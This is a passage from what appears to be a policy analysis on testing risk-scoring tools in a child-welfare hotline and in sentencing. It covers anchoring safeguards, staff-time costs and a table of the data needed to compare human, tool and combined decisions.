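In the hotline case, the screener would write down the main facts of the teacher's account and a first decision before opening the score. Calls about immediate danger would skip this step. A supervisor would discuss cases where the screener's decision conflicts with the score, and a few where they match. Each day, a colleague who knows neither the score nor the first decision would reread some of the dismissed reports, early enough to send someone if a child seems to be in danger.

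If the extra step took five minutes on each of Allegheny's 15,000 calls a year, it would take 1,250 staff hours a year, well over half of one full-time job. The county could reduce that time by asking for a first decision only in a random sample of calls, but the other calls would lose whatever protection the step gives against anchoring.

| Data needed | Sentencing | Hotline |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the advice | Provisional and final sentences | First and final decisions, and time taken |
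| What the person knew | Score, points, source records and lawyers' arguments | Score, records opened and caller's account |
| Human-alone comparison | Random cases in which the judge sees no score | Random families for whom staff see no score |
| AI-alone comparison | The sentence a fixed rule would have given in every case | The tool's recommendation for every report, shown or hidden |
| Errors caught | Practice files with planted mistakes | Planted reports and blind rereading of dismissals |
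| Outcomes | New convictions over equal periods at liberty, and variation between judges | Injury-related hospital visits, including by children whose reports staff dismissed |

Agencies can easily forget to compare people using the tool with the tool alone, because the law may not allow the tool to decide. Without that comparison, an agency can learn whether the tool helps people make better decisions, but not whether their overrides improve on the tool's decisions. The hotline can make the comparison more easily than the court, because hospitals record injuries to children whether or not anyone investigated the report.
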